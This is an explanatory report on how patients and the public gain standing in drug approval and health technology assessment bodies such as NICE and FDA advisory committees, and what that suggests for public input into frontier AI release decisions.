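# Public and affected-party input into frontier AI evaluation and release decisions

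## What it means to have standing in a review

A new medicine usually has to pass two reviews before a public health service pays for it. In the first, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. In the second, a health technology assessment (HTA) body judges whether it is worth paying for, given its benefits, harms and cost. In England that body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations*, a statement from the UK health department, describes NICE's task as judging whether a product is a good use of the health budget compared with other uses of the same money. A drug can pass the first review and fail the second. Patients have won a formal place in both kinds of review, though their rights vary by agency.

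A newer question is whether the public could have a comparable place in the review of an AI model, and whether that would make any difference. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them before release, commonly under a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The developer reports the results in a system card, along with the model's risks and safeguards. For the most part, the developer also makes the release decision, which determines whether a model becomes available, to whom and with what safeguards. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, objects that such decisions rest with a small number of companies and a still smaller number of people inside them. A drug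 company, by contrast, has to submit its evidence to an outside body, and patients have a place in that body's review.

### The parts of standing

Standing is a recognised right to take part in a decision. In court, it means the right to bring a case. A review offers more chances to take part than a lawsuit does, so standing in a review includes the rights to be told that a decision is coming, see the evidence, submit evidence, be heard, receive reasons, and challenge the result.

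Environmental law spells these parts out in unusual detail. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice, applies to decisions such as permits for large industrial plants. EEB (2026), a European network of environmental groups, publishes a digest of rulings by the treaty's compliance committee, and its headings under Article 6 follow the stages of a decision. Participation must begin early, when all options are open (a separate heading covers cases where construction had already started or finished). The public gets free access to all information relevant to the decision and may comment in writing or at a hearing. The authority must take due account of the comments, then promptly announce its decision and give its reasons. A later article lets people contest the decision before a court or another independent body.

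Each part depends on the others. A right to speak is worth little to someone who has not seen the evidence, and a duty to give reasons is weaker if nobody can contest bad ones. Health reviews do not supply every part in full. In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how two decades of NICE recommendations had affected the nation's health. They found that redactions had become common in NICE's published documents, and NICE declined their freedom of information request for some of the missing figures on health benefit. A patient group reading the same documents would face the same gaps.

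People with standing can make a decision-maker listen and explain, but even full standing doesn't guarantee that the decision will go their way. A vote is a further, rarer right that makes its holders decision-makers.

### Affected parties, the public and experts

An affected party is a person or group that benefits from or is harmed by a decision, whether or not they use the product. Gilman gives a clear example in *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, told the tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The landlord was the customer, but the tenants were an affected party. They worried that the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour, and that it would produce evidence for evictions. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal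 complaint, and the landlord eventually dropped the plan.

The general public is a wider group than the affected parties. It includes everyone who pays for a decision or lives under it, and most of them have a stake so small that they may never notice it. The Aarhus Convention makes much the same distinction between "the public" and "the public concerned". An expert brings knowledge of the subject and, ideally, has no stake. These categories overlap, since people who live with a disease know things about it that their doctors do not. Gilman argues that decision-makers should treat affected communities as experts on their own goals, needs and exposure to risk, even if none of their members could build an algorithm.

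Patients and the public may want different things from a drug review, and the arithmetic of health technology assessment (HTA) shows why. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health, and a year at half of full quality of life counts as 0.5. A treatment that gives someone four more years at a quality of 0.75 yields 3 QALYs. If it costs £60,000 more than existing care, the extra cost is £20,000 per QALY.

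The National Health Service (NHS) has a limited budget, so spending more on one treatment leaves less for other patients. The health they forgo is the treatment's opportunity cost. Naci and colleagues put it at one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for every £15,000, the UK health department's estimate of what the NHS spends to produce a QALY with existing services. In 2010 NICE recommended trastuzumab, a cancer drug, for people with metastatic gastric cancer, and its committee accepted a price of £43,206 per QALY. By the £15,000 estimate, other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one gained by patients with gastric cancer. For ultra-rare diseases, where NICE will accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (2021) put the likely loss at between 6 and 60 QALYs for each one gained.

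Patients with gastric cancer know who they are and can send someone to the meeting, but the people who lose the 2.88 QALYs do not know they are losing anything, and no charity represents them. It is also unclear whether the public shares the patients' priorities. NICE gives extra weight to some patients with severe or unmet needs, but Naci and colleagues cite national surveys and qualitative studies that found no public support for this.

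They estimate that new drugs produced 3.75 million QALYs from 2000 to 2020 at an extra cost of £75.1 billion, and that the same money would have produced 5 million in existing services. The result depends heavily on the assumption that existing services produce a QALY for £15,000. The new drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so there is no net loss if existing services cost at least that much, and at £30,000 there is a net gain.

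In April 2026, after a trade deal with the United States, NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–30,000 to £25,000–35,000 per QALY. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated that the deal as a whole, which also cuts the rebates that drug companies pay back, would lead to 229,000 excess deaths by 2036 if the NHS gets no new money to cover it. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* responds that the figure is as uncertain as the contested estimate of opportunity cost it relies on, and that it counts costs but leaves out benefits. The size of the loss is disputed, but it is not disputed that a payer with a fixed budget imposes some loss on people who have no part in its decisions.

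An AI release can divide people in a similar way, even though it involves no fixed budget, because the people who gain from a capable model may not be the ones its misuse would hurt. IHRB prefers the word "rights-holders" to "stakeholders" because many of the people whose lives an AI system changes never agreed to it and may not know about it.

### Arnstein's ladder and ceremonial input

The best-known account of how participation goes wrong comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as citizen power and ranked its forms by how much power they gave citizens.

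| Rung | Arnstein's group | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of policy and management |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A negotiated share in planning and decisions |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Seats from which to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that the answers count |
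| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information that flows one way, often late |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Activities meant to "cure" the participants |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Places on rubber-stamp committees |

Tokenism occupies the middle rungs of the ladder, where citizens can hear and speak but cannot make anyone heed them. At one meeting in New Haven, officials presented a grant proposal that residents had not helped write, then asked for a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic. In Providence, black residents asked why their half of a neighbourhood would get two small playgrounds and the white half four. A city official answered with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot, and the residents endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see fairer options.

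Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power with residents to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because citizens angrily demanded it. In Philadelphia, residents won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council.

On a strict reading of Arnstein's ladder, someone whose standing lets them see the evidence, submit more and address the committee, but not vote, is on the fourth or fifth rung, which she classes as tokenism. But she objects to consultation because nothing assures citizens that officials will take their ideas into account. Published reasons and a right of challenge provide some of that assurance, and her account of the rung includes neither. Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* makes a related objection, that consultation is sometimes a legally recognised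 way of holding a government to account. The point is sound, although Delib sells consultation software and so has an interest in making it.

Arnstein's own evidence also shows that participation on a low rung can matter. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents, who paid high prices at local shops, needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had been given no power over the plan, but they were able to change it because they knew something the planners did not and the plan was still open.

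The rung alone does not show whether the input could have affected the outcome, which is what matters. Input is ceremonial if a decision-maker collects and acknowledges it but it could not have changed the decision. This is close to Arnstein's "empty ritual", but it emphasizes whether the outcome could have been different rather than who holds power. The decision may already be final when the consultation opens, which is why Gilman wants participation to start before decision-makers become attached to a plan. The people listening may have no authority over the result, or, as in New Haven, the questions may leave out every disputed choice. A seat on a board can also be ceremonial if officials pick the occupant and can always outvote them.

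The definition uses the phrase "could not have changed". IHRB's test, whether engagement "shifts outcomes", is stricter. A committee would fail it if it read a patient group's submission closely and rejected it for good reasons, or if it was already going to do what the group wanted. "Could have" avoids both results but is harder to prove, because the proof concerns a decision that nobody made.

Another reason not to treat the ladder as a scale from bad to good is that it sets citizens against officials, though Arnstein conceded that neither side is a single bloc. In the trastuzumab case, the conflict is between two groups of patients. Full control for people with gastric cancer would put them on the top rung but give no say to the patients who would lose care to fund the drug.

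### Three reasons for participation, three tests

People who argue for participation tend to give the same few reasons. HTAi, the international professional society for health technology assessment, lists several values behind patient involvement, among them relevance, fairness and legitimacy. The preamble to the Aarhus Convention cites better decisions, a chance for the public to express its concerns, accountability and public support. These reasons call for different tests, though they usually appear together, as if one good process would serve them all.

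One reason to consult is to get better evidence. HTAi lists this reason under relevance, because patients know things that belong in the assessment and that other sources lack. A body that consults for this reason succeeds if the input tells it something new that bears on the decision, as happened in Denver. There is some general support for expecting this. Gilman cites a 2008 review from the US National Academies, edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern, which found that public participation in environmental decisions is associated with better results on average. The association doesn't establish that participation caused the better results, and Gilman adds that the benefits depend on the quality of the process.

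A process is fair if the people who bear the consequences of a decision had the same opportunities to take part as everyone else with an interest in it, including the manufacturer. The test is to check who held each part of standing. Fairness doesn't depend on whether anyone learned anything from the hearing or whether the decision was right.

Legitimacy concerns whether people, especially those who lose out, have reason to accept that the body was entitled to make the decision. A survey of their satisfaction needs a separate check on whether their input could have changed anything. Gilman argues that people tend to trust a process when they understand it and have influence over it, but a well-run process that gives them no influence may also satisfy them, at least for a while. Arnstein complained that participation without power lets officials claim to have considered all sides.

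A survey of a thousand patients about the risks they would accept may give a committee excellent evidence without giving any of those patients standing in the review. An AI developer could survey people in the same way about releasing a model, without telling anyone when the decision was due or the reasons for it.

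## Giving patients a place in the procedure

For most of the twentieth century, patients contributed to drug reviews only as sources of data. Doctors recorded what a drug did to them, the manufacturer compiled the results, and officials and scientific advisers argued over what the results meant. Patients have since gained a place in that argument, by different routes in different countries, and what they gained depended a good deal on what they could withhold or threaten to do.

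### From protest to invitation

By the autumn of 1988 the FDA had approved only one drug against HIV, AZT, and many people with AIDS expected to die before it approved another. On 11 October the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) and its allies brought more than a thousand demonstrators to the agency's headquarters in Maryland, where police arrested more than 170 of them. Later that month the FDA issued rules to speed up approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. It had started work on the rules before the protest, so the demonstrators deserve only part of the credit.

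The agency also began to involve patients. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, the FDA's patient engagement began with an AIDS coordination office in 1988, and a patient representative first joined an advisory committee within five years. An advisory committee, or "adcomm", is a panel of outside experts that discusses difficult applications in public and advises the agency on them. *Patient Engagement and Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Review* (Bertelsen, Dewulf and colleagues, 2023) mentions an FDA patient advisory committee on HIV/AIDS, also from 1988, as an early case of a regulator involving patients.

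Protest won the activists a hearing, and they made use of it by learning the science. Members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee studied trial protocols with the help of Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist. Steven Epstein's history of the movement, *Impure Science* (1996), describes their arguments with researchers over how to run trials. Researchers often excluded people taking other medicines, because that made the new drug's effect easier to isolate. The activists replied that most people with AIDS took several medicines, so doctors would learn little about their own patients from a trial in unusually "clean" ones. They also thought it wrong to make people give up drugs that prevented pneumonia in order to enter a trial. Some government statisticians came to agree with them.

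The activists also had leverage over the researchers, who could not run trials without them. A participant who suspected a placebo could have a chemist test the capsule, share pills with a friend in the other arm or secretly take a second drug. If enough participants did so, the trial was worthless. A design that patients accepted was therefore more likely to produce a usable result.

The AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a research network funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), at first kept its meetings closed. In 1990, the year of a large demonstration at the NIH, it opened its meetings and gave community representatives voting seats on its committees. These representatives did not always want faster approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA to withhold quick approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, and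 to require a large trial. Other AIDS groups objected strongly.

In England, patients had a place from the start. The government set up NICE in 1999, partly to end "postcode rationing", in which access to a treatment depended on where a person lived. NICE promised at least two lay members with full voting rights on every committee, at a time when one lay member was considered good practice in the health service. From 2001 it also invited patient experts to its drug appraisals. Patients' leverage was mostly political, since they could not spoil a trial by walking out of an appraisal. NICE would have to refuse drugs to people who wanted them, and a refusal is easier to defend if those people have been heard.

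Patient organisations could also take their complaints to Parliament. In 2012 one told the Health Select Committee that it was unclear what NICE wanted from patient submissions, and NICE rewrote its template. A 2015 review of NICE still found that patients felt "second-best" to clinicians.

Canada's Drug Agency, formerly called CADTH, is the national assessment body that advises the country's public drug plans on which medicines to cover. In 2010 it invited patient groups to contribute to its drug reviews, according to *Patients’ perspectives can be integrated in health technology assessments* (Berglas, Jutai and colleagues, 2016). Canadian groups had asked to take part. The agency also had its own reasons to include them, since patients know things about an illness that a trial may not measure, and an open process makes an unpopular decision easier to accept.

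Between 2010 and 2015, 114 groups made 297 submissions, which fed into 142 recommendations. Staff summarise the submissions for each drug and ask the groups to check the summary. Two public members of the expert committee then present the patients' perspectives at the start of its discussion. As of 2016, however, the committee's framework for making recommendations did not explicitly mention patients' values or preferences. The groups had secured an early place in the process, but they had little leverage if the committee gave their submissions no weight.

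### A drug's passage through NICE

A NICE appraisal begins with the scope, a short document that sets out which patients the appraisal covers, which existing treatments NICE will compare with the new drug, and which outcomes it will consider. NICE sends a draft to the manufacturer, patient organisations, professional bodies and other interested parties, who may comment in writing or at a workshop. A patient group that wants the committee to consider fatigue or the burden of hospital visits, for example, does best to ask at this stage, before anyone has built an economic model that leaves it out.

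NICE then asks for evidence. The manufacturer submits its trial results and economic model, and an independent academic group critiques both. Patient organisations fill in a template about life with the condition, which includes a section for the five points they most want the committee to notice. They also nominate patient experts. NICE invites two, who each submit a written statement, and tries to choose people with different kinds of experience. One might work for a patient organisation and know many people's experiences, while the other might have taken the drug. A named member of NICE's staff helps the experts prepare.

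Three committee members usually take the lead at the meeting, an arrangement NICE first tried in 2008. One covers clinical effectiveness, one covers cost-effectiveness, and a lay member presents the patient evidence. The patient experts and clinical experts speak and answer questions, and the company's representatives may respond. The public may watch the open part of the meeting.

In the appraisal of vedolizumab, a drug for ulcerative colitis, two patient experts described being unable to work and needing to stay at home. They accepted that they would probably need surgery one day, but said they valued a drug that could delay it because the operation is irreversible and may affect fertility. Patient experts leave before the committee settles its recommendation in private, but the lay members stay, and they vote if the committee cannot reach a consensus.

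If the committee intends to refuse the drug or restrict its use, NICE normally publishes draft guidance for consultation, with the reasons. The company, patient organisations and the public may comment, and the committee meets again to consider the comments. A patient group can use this stage to point out a misunderstanding or supply information the committee said it lacked. If the committee recommends the drug in full, NICE can usually go straight to final draft guidance.

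The company, the professional bodies and the patient organisations that took part may appeal against the final draft. Individual patient experts and members of the public may not. An appellant must argue that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence. The appeal panel doesn't decide whether the NHS should have the drug. If it upholds an appeal, it normally sends the matter back to the committee, which may reach the same recommendation after correcting the fault. If there is no appeal, or the appeal fails, NICE publishes its guidance, and the NHS in England must normally fund a recommended drug within three months.

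Published guidance explains the committee's reasoning, but a patient group may still struggle to find out what effect its own submission had. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE borrowed an idea from Canada and drew up feedback letters that tell groups where their evidence had an impact or revealed something new.

NICE involves patients differently for other technologies. When it assesses a diagnostic test, it recruits a patient or carer who knows the condition as a voting member of the committee for that topic. For new surgical procedures, it collects patients' experiences through anonymous questionnaires. For some devices, such as a monitor that surgeons use while the patient is unconscious, it may involve no individual patients because they would have little to report.

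This flexibility is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a right, which applies even when the staff in charge of a case think it unnecessary. In its three-year involvement strategy, which began in August 2024, NICE promises to tailor involvement "on a case-by-case basis" and to remove barriers such as complex committee structures. That may well bring in people who would never fill in a template. The strategy sets aims and measures of success, but it adds no formal entitlements.

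### The same rights at other agencies

The table compares what patients may do at seven decision points, two of them run by the European Union. It describes each system in general terms. Agencies often revise their procedures, so anyone who plans to rely on a particular right should check the agency's current rules.

| Body | Submit evidence | Attend | Speak | Vote | Receive reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
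| NICE, drug appraisals | Patient groups and patient experts | Patient experts; the public may watch the open part | Patient experts | Lay members | With the guidance | Patient groups that took part |
| Canada's Drug Agency | Patient groups | Public members of the committee | Public members, who present the groups' views | Public members | With the recommendation | Company, not patient groups |
| Germany's Federal Joint Committee | Patient representatives, who may also table motions | Yes, including when the committee decides | Yes | No | With the decision | None comes with the seat |
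| Scottish Medicines Consortium | Patient groups | Groups that made a submission | To answer questions | Not patient groups | With the advice | Company, not patient groups |
| European Medicines Agency, main committee | Patients and groups, on request | By invitation | By invitation | No | In a public assessment report | Company, not patient groups |
| EU joint clinical assessments | Patients chosen as experts on the condition | By invitation | By invitation | No | In a public report | None for patients |
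| FDA advisory committees | Anyone | Anyone, in open sessions | Patient representatives; others in the public hearing | Some patient representatives | The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves | Company; others may petition |

Nearly every agency lets patients submit evidence, but hardly any let them appeal. Companies can usually request a review of a decision that goes against them. NICE is unusual in also letting patient organisations appeal, though only on narrow grounds.

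Germany has gone furthest in giving patients a formal role without a vote. The Federal Joint Committee decides what the country's statutory health insurance covers, and its voting members come mainly from the insurers, hospitals, doctors and dentists. Since 2004 German law has let patient organisations send representatives who can join the discussion, propose motions and be present for the decision. By proposing a motion, they can put a subject on the agenda, whereas a patient expert at NICE can only respond to a subject NICE has chosen.

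In Scotland, if the first review of a drug for a very rare or end-of-life condition is unfavorable, the company can ask for a meeting at which patient groups and clinicians describe benefits that the standard analysis may have missed. Patient groups can't call the meeting themselves. They and the clinicians write a joint statement, which the committee reviewing the drug has to consider.

At the European Medicines Agency, which reviews drugs for sale across the EU, patients' representatives are full voting members of the safety committee. The main committee, which recommends whether to approve a drug, has no seat for them. Its members come from the national regulators, and it consults patients as experts when it wants their help.

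The EU's joint clinical assessments added another stage in January 2025, starting with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene treatments. Drugs for rare diseases are due to follow in 2028 and other new medicines in 2030. National HTA bodies work together on a single report that compares a drug's clinical effects with those of existing treatments, and each country still decides price and funding for itself. The assessors consult individual patients on the scope and the draft report, but the patients do not vote on either.

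A patient group that works only at the national level could now be too late to influence the European scope. If that scope left out an outcome that mattered to patients, a national committee would have to find the evidence elsewhere. A patient who persuades the European assessors to include the outcome gets it included for every country.

All these agencies serve rich countries. Bertelsen and colleagues searched worldwide for projects and guidance on patient involvement and found 53, of which one came from Africa and one from Latin America. They relied on Google and their own professional networks, so they probably missed some, but the imbalance is too large for that alone to explain.

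### A vote or a right to give evidence

Someone who designs a scheme has to decide whether the people it brings in should vote or testify. One argument for a vote is that a witness goes home after testifying, while a voting member stays and can object if the committee misremembers what she said or decides that it doesn't matter.

In a 2012 NICE survey of its committee members, 74 per cent said that giving a lay member the lead on patient evidence had improved how NICE addressed patient issues. The members were judging their own committees, so the figure is better evidence that they accepted the role than that it was effective. Most patient experts rated their experience at NICE as good or excellent, but some felt they lacked a secure place in the procedure, and one complained that the meetings were not designed for "really listening" to patients.

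A vote also goes on the record. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* draws on interviews with 30 current and former committee members, 87 per cent of whom gave voting the highest score for importance. Members have an obvious interest in keeping their votes, but it is hard to dispute the report's point that a vote makes each member take a position and gives the agency a clear answer. The committees only advise, so the FDA can ignore that answer, but it must do so publicly.

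The Federation of American Scientists reports that some FDA advisory committees have no patient representative and that the representatives who do serve cannot always vote. It recommends a patient representative on every committee that reviews medical products.

One argument for having patients testify rather than vote is that a voter is supposed to be impartial. The FDA asks its patient representatives to have personal experience of a disease, as a patient or main carer, but also to be impartial and to comply with federal ethics rules, such as those on owning shares in affected companies. A witness can be openly partisan. A committee can also hear many witnesses, but it has room for only one or two patient members, whose votes may not change the outcome.

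The July 2026 meeting on deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is an example. BioSpace's *FDA advisers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy* reports that a patient representative on the committee criticised the FDA for dismissing data on technical grounds. A patient advocate voted for the therapy despite some doubts, saying the families had no alternative. The committee voted 9–3 against approval. The FDA had asked it whether there was "substantial evidence of effectiveness" for the heart disease that Duchenne causes, and one member who voted no was frustrated by the wording. Someone who believed that patients would reasonably accept an uncertain benefit could not express that view by voting on this question.

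People without a vote can sometimes apply more pressure than voting members. When the FDA considered eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne, an advocacy organisation brought hundreds of patients, carers and supporters to the committee meeting. The committee voted 7–3 against the drug for lack of evidence, but the head of the FDA's drug centre overrode the objections and had it approved. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many people attribute the approval to the advocates, but how much they influenced it is harder to establish. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, protested that listening to what matters to patients does not mean approving drugs on anecdotes that the data do not support.

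Whether patients should vote or only testify depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. When a regulator weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, both fall mainly on the people who will take it, so there is a good case for giving someone like them a vote. A payer with a fixed budget is also deciding what other patients will lose, so someone who votes on behalf of people with one disease has a conflict of interest. NICE usually gives the vote to lay members, who take a general view across many topics, and has people with the disease testify. This gives those patients less power, but it protects the people who never learn that a decision affected them.

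### The FDA's advisory meetings in 2025 and 2026

Patients can speak at an FDA advisory committee meeting only if the agency holds one. When a drug contains a new active ingredient, US law requires the FDA either to consult a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it did not, and the agency has increasingly chosen to explain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA sent 55 per cent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6 per cent of those it approved in 2021.

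The meetings nearly stopped in 2025. Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner that spring, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, cut them back sharply. An earlier meeting on deramiocel, planned for July 2025, was among those cancelled. According to BioSpace's *Capricor thrown for another loop as FDA sets adcomm*, it appeared in the government's public listings in June and was gone ten minutes later, and the manufacturer's chief executive could not tell investors why. The FDA then rejected the therapy without a committee. Families who might have spoken lost the chance, and they had no right to insist on a meeting.

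In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering an end to meetings on individual drugs, which he thought redundant and laborious. He later seemed to retreat from this and resigned in November. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies of seven meetings that year, against an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against its advisers in three of the seven cases, compared with 16 per cent of cases from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, and the disagreements went both ways, with two approvals after negative votes and one rejection after a positive vote.

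After July 2025, nine months passed without an FDA committee meeting on a drug. Then, on 30 April 2026, the agency's cancer advisers considered two AstraZeneca products and voted 6–3 against one and 7–1 for the other, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. Prasad and Makary both left the agency around that time. Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner in May, wanted more meetings, and the FDA scheduled several for the summer.

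The committees had lost members in the meantime. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, published shortly before the deramiocel meeting, noted that the committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members. The FDA could name the rest as late as two days before the meeting. A patient group preparing to address such a committee could hardly know who would be on it, or whether any of them understood the disease. The FDA rejected deramiocel again in November, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*, so this time its decision matched the committee's vote.

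Meetings on individual drugs have therefore returned, but on a small scale and with no guarantee that they will last. On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit scientific experts and consumer voices for its committees. Diamantas's resignation was to take effect on 4 December, and BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down* identifies his successor as a physician who had already led the agency for a few months in early 2025.

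## Choosing who speaks for patients and handling industry money

An agency that includes patients on its committees has to decide how to choose them. Nobody elects patient experts, and no patient has experienced every form of a disease, so the way an agency recruits people affects what its committees hear. Industry money also affects what they hear, because many organisations that speak for patients get some of their funding from drug companies.

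### Finding a spokesperson

NICE relies on patient organisations to nominate its patient experts, and Canada's Drug Agency relies on them for written submissions. An organisation can draw on the experience of hundreds of members and help a nervous witness prepare. But nomination leaves out people whose disease has no organisation, and it tends to miss those who never joined the organisation for their disease. The organisation choosing a nominee is unlikely to know someone who is newly diagnosed, very ill or working two jobs.

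Small organisations can miss out too. *Strengthening the patient voice in NICE's decision-making*, an October 2025 report by the Specialised Healthcare Alliance, a coalition concerned with rare conditions, draws on 11 survey responses and six interviews, so it can show what goes wrong but not how often. Members said NICE's staff helped readily when asked, but newcomers didn't know they could ask for a later deadline. One patient expert pulled out of a committee meeting because of the paperwork and time involved. None of the nine members who answered the question could say whether NICE had become easier to deal with for people from ethnic minorities or those facing language barriers.

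Open recruitment lets people put themselves forward. NICE advertises for its lay members, and the FDA's September 2026 recruitment drive works similarly. The public session of an FDA advisory committee is even more open, since anyone may ask to speak. Open recruitment can reach people who don't belong to an organisation, provided they see the notice and have the time, the confidence and sometimes the money to respond. Zuckerman (2006) reported in *FDA Advisory Committees* that members of the public travelled at their own expense, sometimes to speak for two or three minutes, while companies often paid the fares of people who supported their products.

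A lay member doesn't represent any single disease, so in principle she should give patients without a charity as much attention as everyone else. In practice, she may have little to present if no group has written in. FasterCures (2024), a US centre that works on medical research policy, proposed that nearly every FDA advisory committee have one patient and one patient advocate as permanent voting members. But a permanent patient member would seldom have the disease under discussion, and so would be in much the same position as a lay member at NICE.

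Random selection makes it hard for a company or charity to place its own candidate. Organisers usually invite people by lot, then choose a group that resembles the population from those who accept. This method is a poor way to find patients. If a disease affects one person in 2,000, a random group of 56 has less than a 3 per cent chance of including anyone who has it. A lottery suits questions about what the public should pay for, but people who have a disease are needed to answer questions about living with it.

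None of these routes reliably reaches a patient who has no organisation and doesn't volunteer. An agency that wants to hear from these patients has to look for them, for example through clinics or disease registries, and may have to interview them privately instead of bringing them to a meeting.

### Hearing from those who bear the cost

NICE has also tried to hear from the people who pay for its decisions and may lose care because of them. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, chosen from open applications to reflect the population. The council met for a few days at a time to discuss moral questions that arise in many appraisals, such as whether a patient's age should count. It did not review individual drugs, and its advice did not bind NICE. In 2006 most members favoured some form of "rule of rescue", an exception for people in immediate danger of death, but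 NICE did not adopt one.

NICE later replaced the council with NICE Listens, a series of public dialogues, each with new participants. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *NICE Listens* (2024) describes a dialogue on how NICE should choose topics for its guidance. Professional recruiters found 56 people in Birmingham, London, Plymouth and Preston, using quotas for characteristics such as health experience. Each participant received £375. In November and December 2023, they attended two half-day meetings and three two-hour online workshops, where they questioned specialists and worked through case studies.

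NICE proposed six factors for participants to consider. Participants ranked health and care need and the availability of evidence first, though they assumed that some evidence would nearly always exist because they counted patients' experiences. Effects on budgets and the health system came next. Health inequalities and environmental sustainability came last, partly because participants doubted that NICE could do much about causes such as poor housing.

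Some participants changed their minds during the discussions, whereas an opinion poll would have recorded only their first reactions. Many had not known about health inequalities, and a few did not accept that they existed. A case study on maternal deaths among women from different ethnic groups made participants see the subject as more important, because it concerned unequal care that NICE could influence. A case study on cold homes impressed them less, because the problem depended on landlords and energy suppliers.

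Thinks Insight & Strategy, the research firm that ran the dialogue, drew its eight principles from transcripts and notes. The participants did not write or vote on them. Under these principles, NICE should, among other things, explain how it makes decisions, favour guidance with a direct effect on health, and not let budgets distract it from the people receiving care. Participants worried about the strain on the health service but were willing to accept high costs where the need was great.

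The dialogue did not cover medicines, which NICE selects through a separate process, so this isn't evidence that the public supports paying more for new drugs. Nobody asked participants how much care other patients should give up for a particular cancer drug, the question on which patients and the wider public conflict most sharply.

### Company money in patient groups

The patient groups that appear before NICE often have financial ties to the companies whose drugs it is judging. The Observer's *Revealed* (2023) found that 138 of 173 NICE drug appraisals since April 2021 had involved a patient group with a financial link to the drug's maker. The count includes appraisals where the group received the money only afterward, so it overstates how many involved a tie at the time.

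In a 2023 BMJ opinion article, *UK's NICE must improve its approach to conflicts of interest*, Parvanova, Gentilini and their co-authors use the weight-loss drug semaglutide as an example. Two charities supported wider access to the drug and longer treatment. Their representatives declared payments from its maker, Novo Nordisk, as the rules required, and NICE let them take part. Parvanova and colleagues argue that NICE might struggle to find independent experts on a rare disease but is unlikely to have that problem with obesity.

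The article recommends three changes. NICE should set each group's declaration beside its accounts, to show how far the group depends on industry. It should ask about payments going back more than 12 months. And it should take contributions through an online platform, as France's assessment body does, to hear from a wider range of groups. The article has no data of its own, but it cites a 2019 study which found that NICE's committees knew about fewer than a quarter of the groups' direct financial interests. A comment in The BMJ on research into 53 patient organisations at NICE pointed out that the average payment looked modest, in absolute terms and as a share of a group's income.

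NICE has since required nominated experts to declare what their organisation received from the maker of the drug under review. It says it does not exclude experts whose organisations received money because they are witnesses and do not make the decision. Committee members, who do, usually have to leave if they have a direct financial interest. NICE also argues that, because the manufacturer may attend the meeting, it would be disproportionate to treat patients more strictly than the company. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Everyone in the room knows whose interests the company's representative serves, while a patient's evidence carries weight partly because listeners assume it is independent.

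It is harder to tell whether the money changes what groups say. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) examined 372 submissions from 93 groups to Canada's two drug-funding reviews, one for cancer drugs and one for other medicines. In 87 per cent of the submissions, the group declared a tie to at least one drug company or industry lobby group. Two readers who did not know about the ties judged whether each group's view of the drug was positive, neutral or negative. Views and funding could be compared in 268 cases.

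| Declared funding | Submissions | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the drug's maker | 216 | 191 | 23 | 2 |
| From other drug companies only | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| None from drug companies | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

Groups favoured the drug about 90 per cent of the time, and those without the maker's money were no less favourable than those with it, probably because people write in about a drug when they want it. This finding doesn't show that the money is harmless, since only 23 submissions came from groups with no industry funding. Companies may also prefer to fund groups that are already enthusiastic, and some groups may be unable to afford to write a submission without funding, so a group that doubted a drug's value might never appear in the data.

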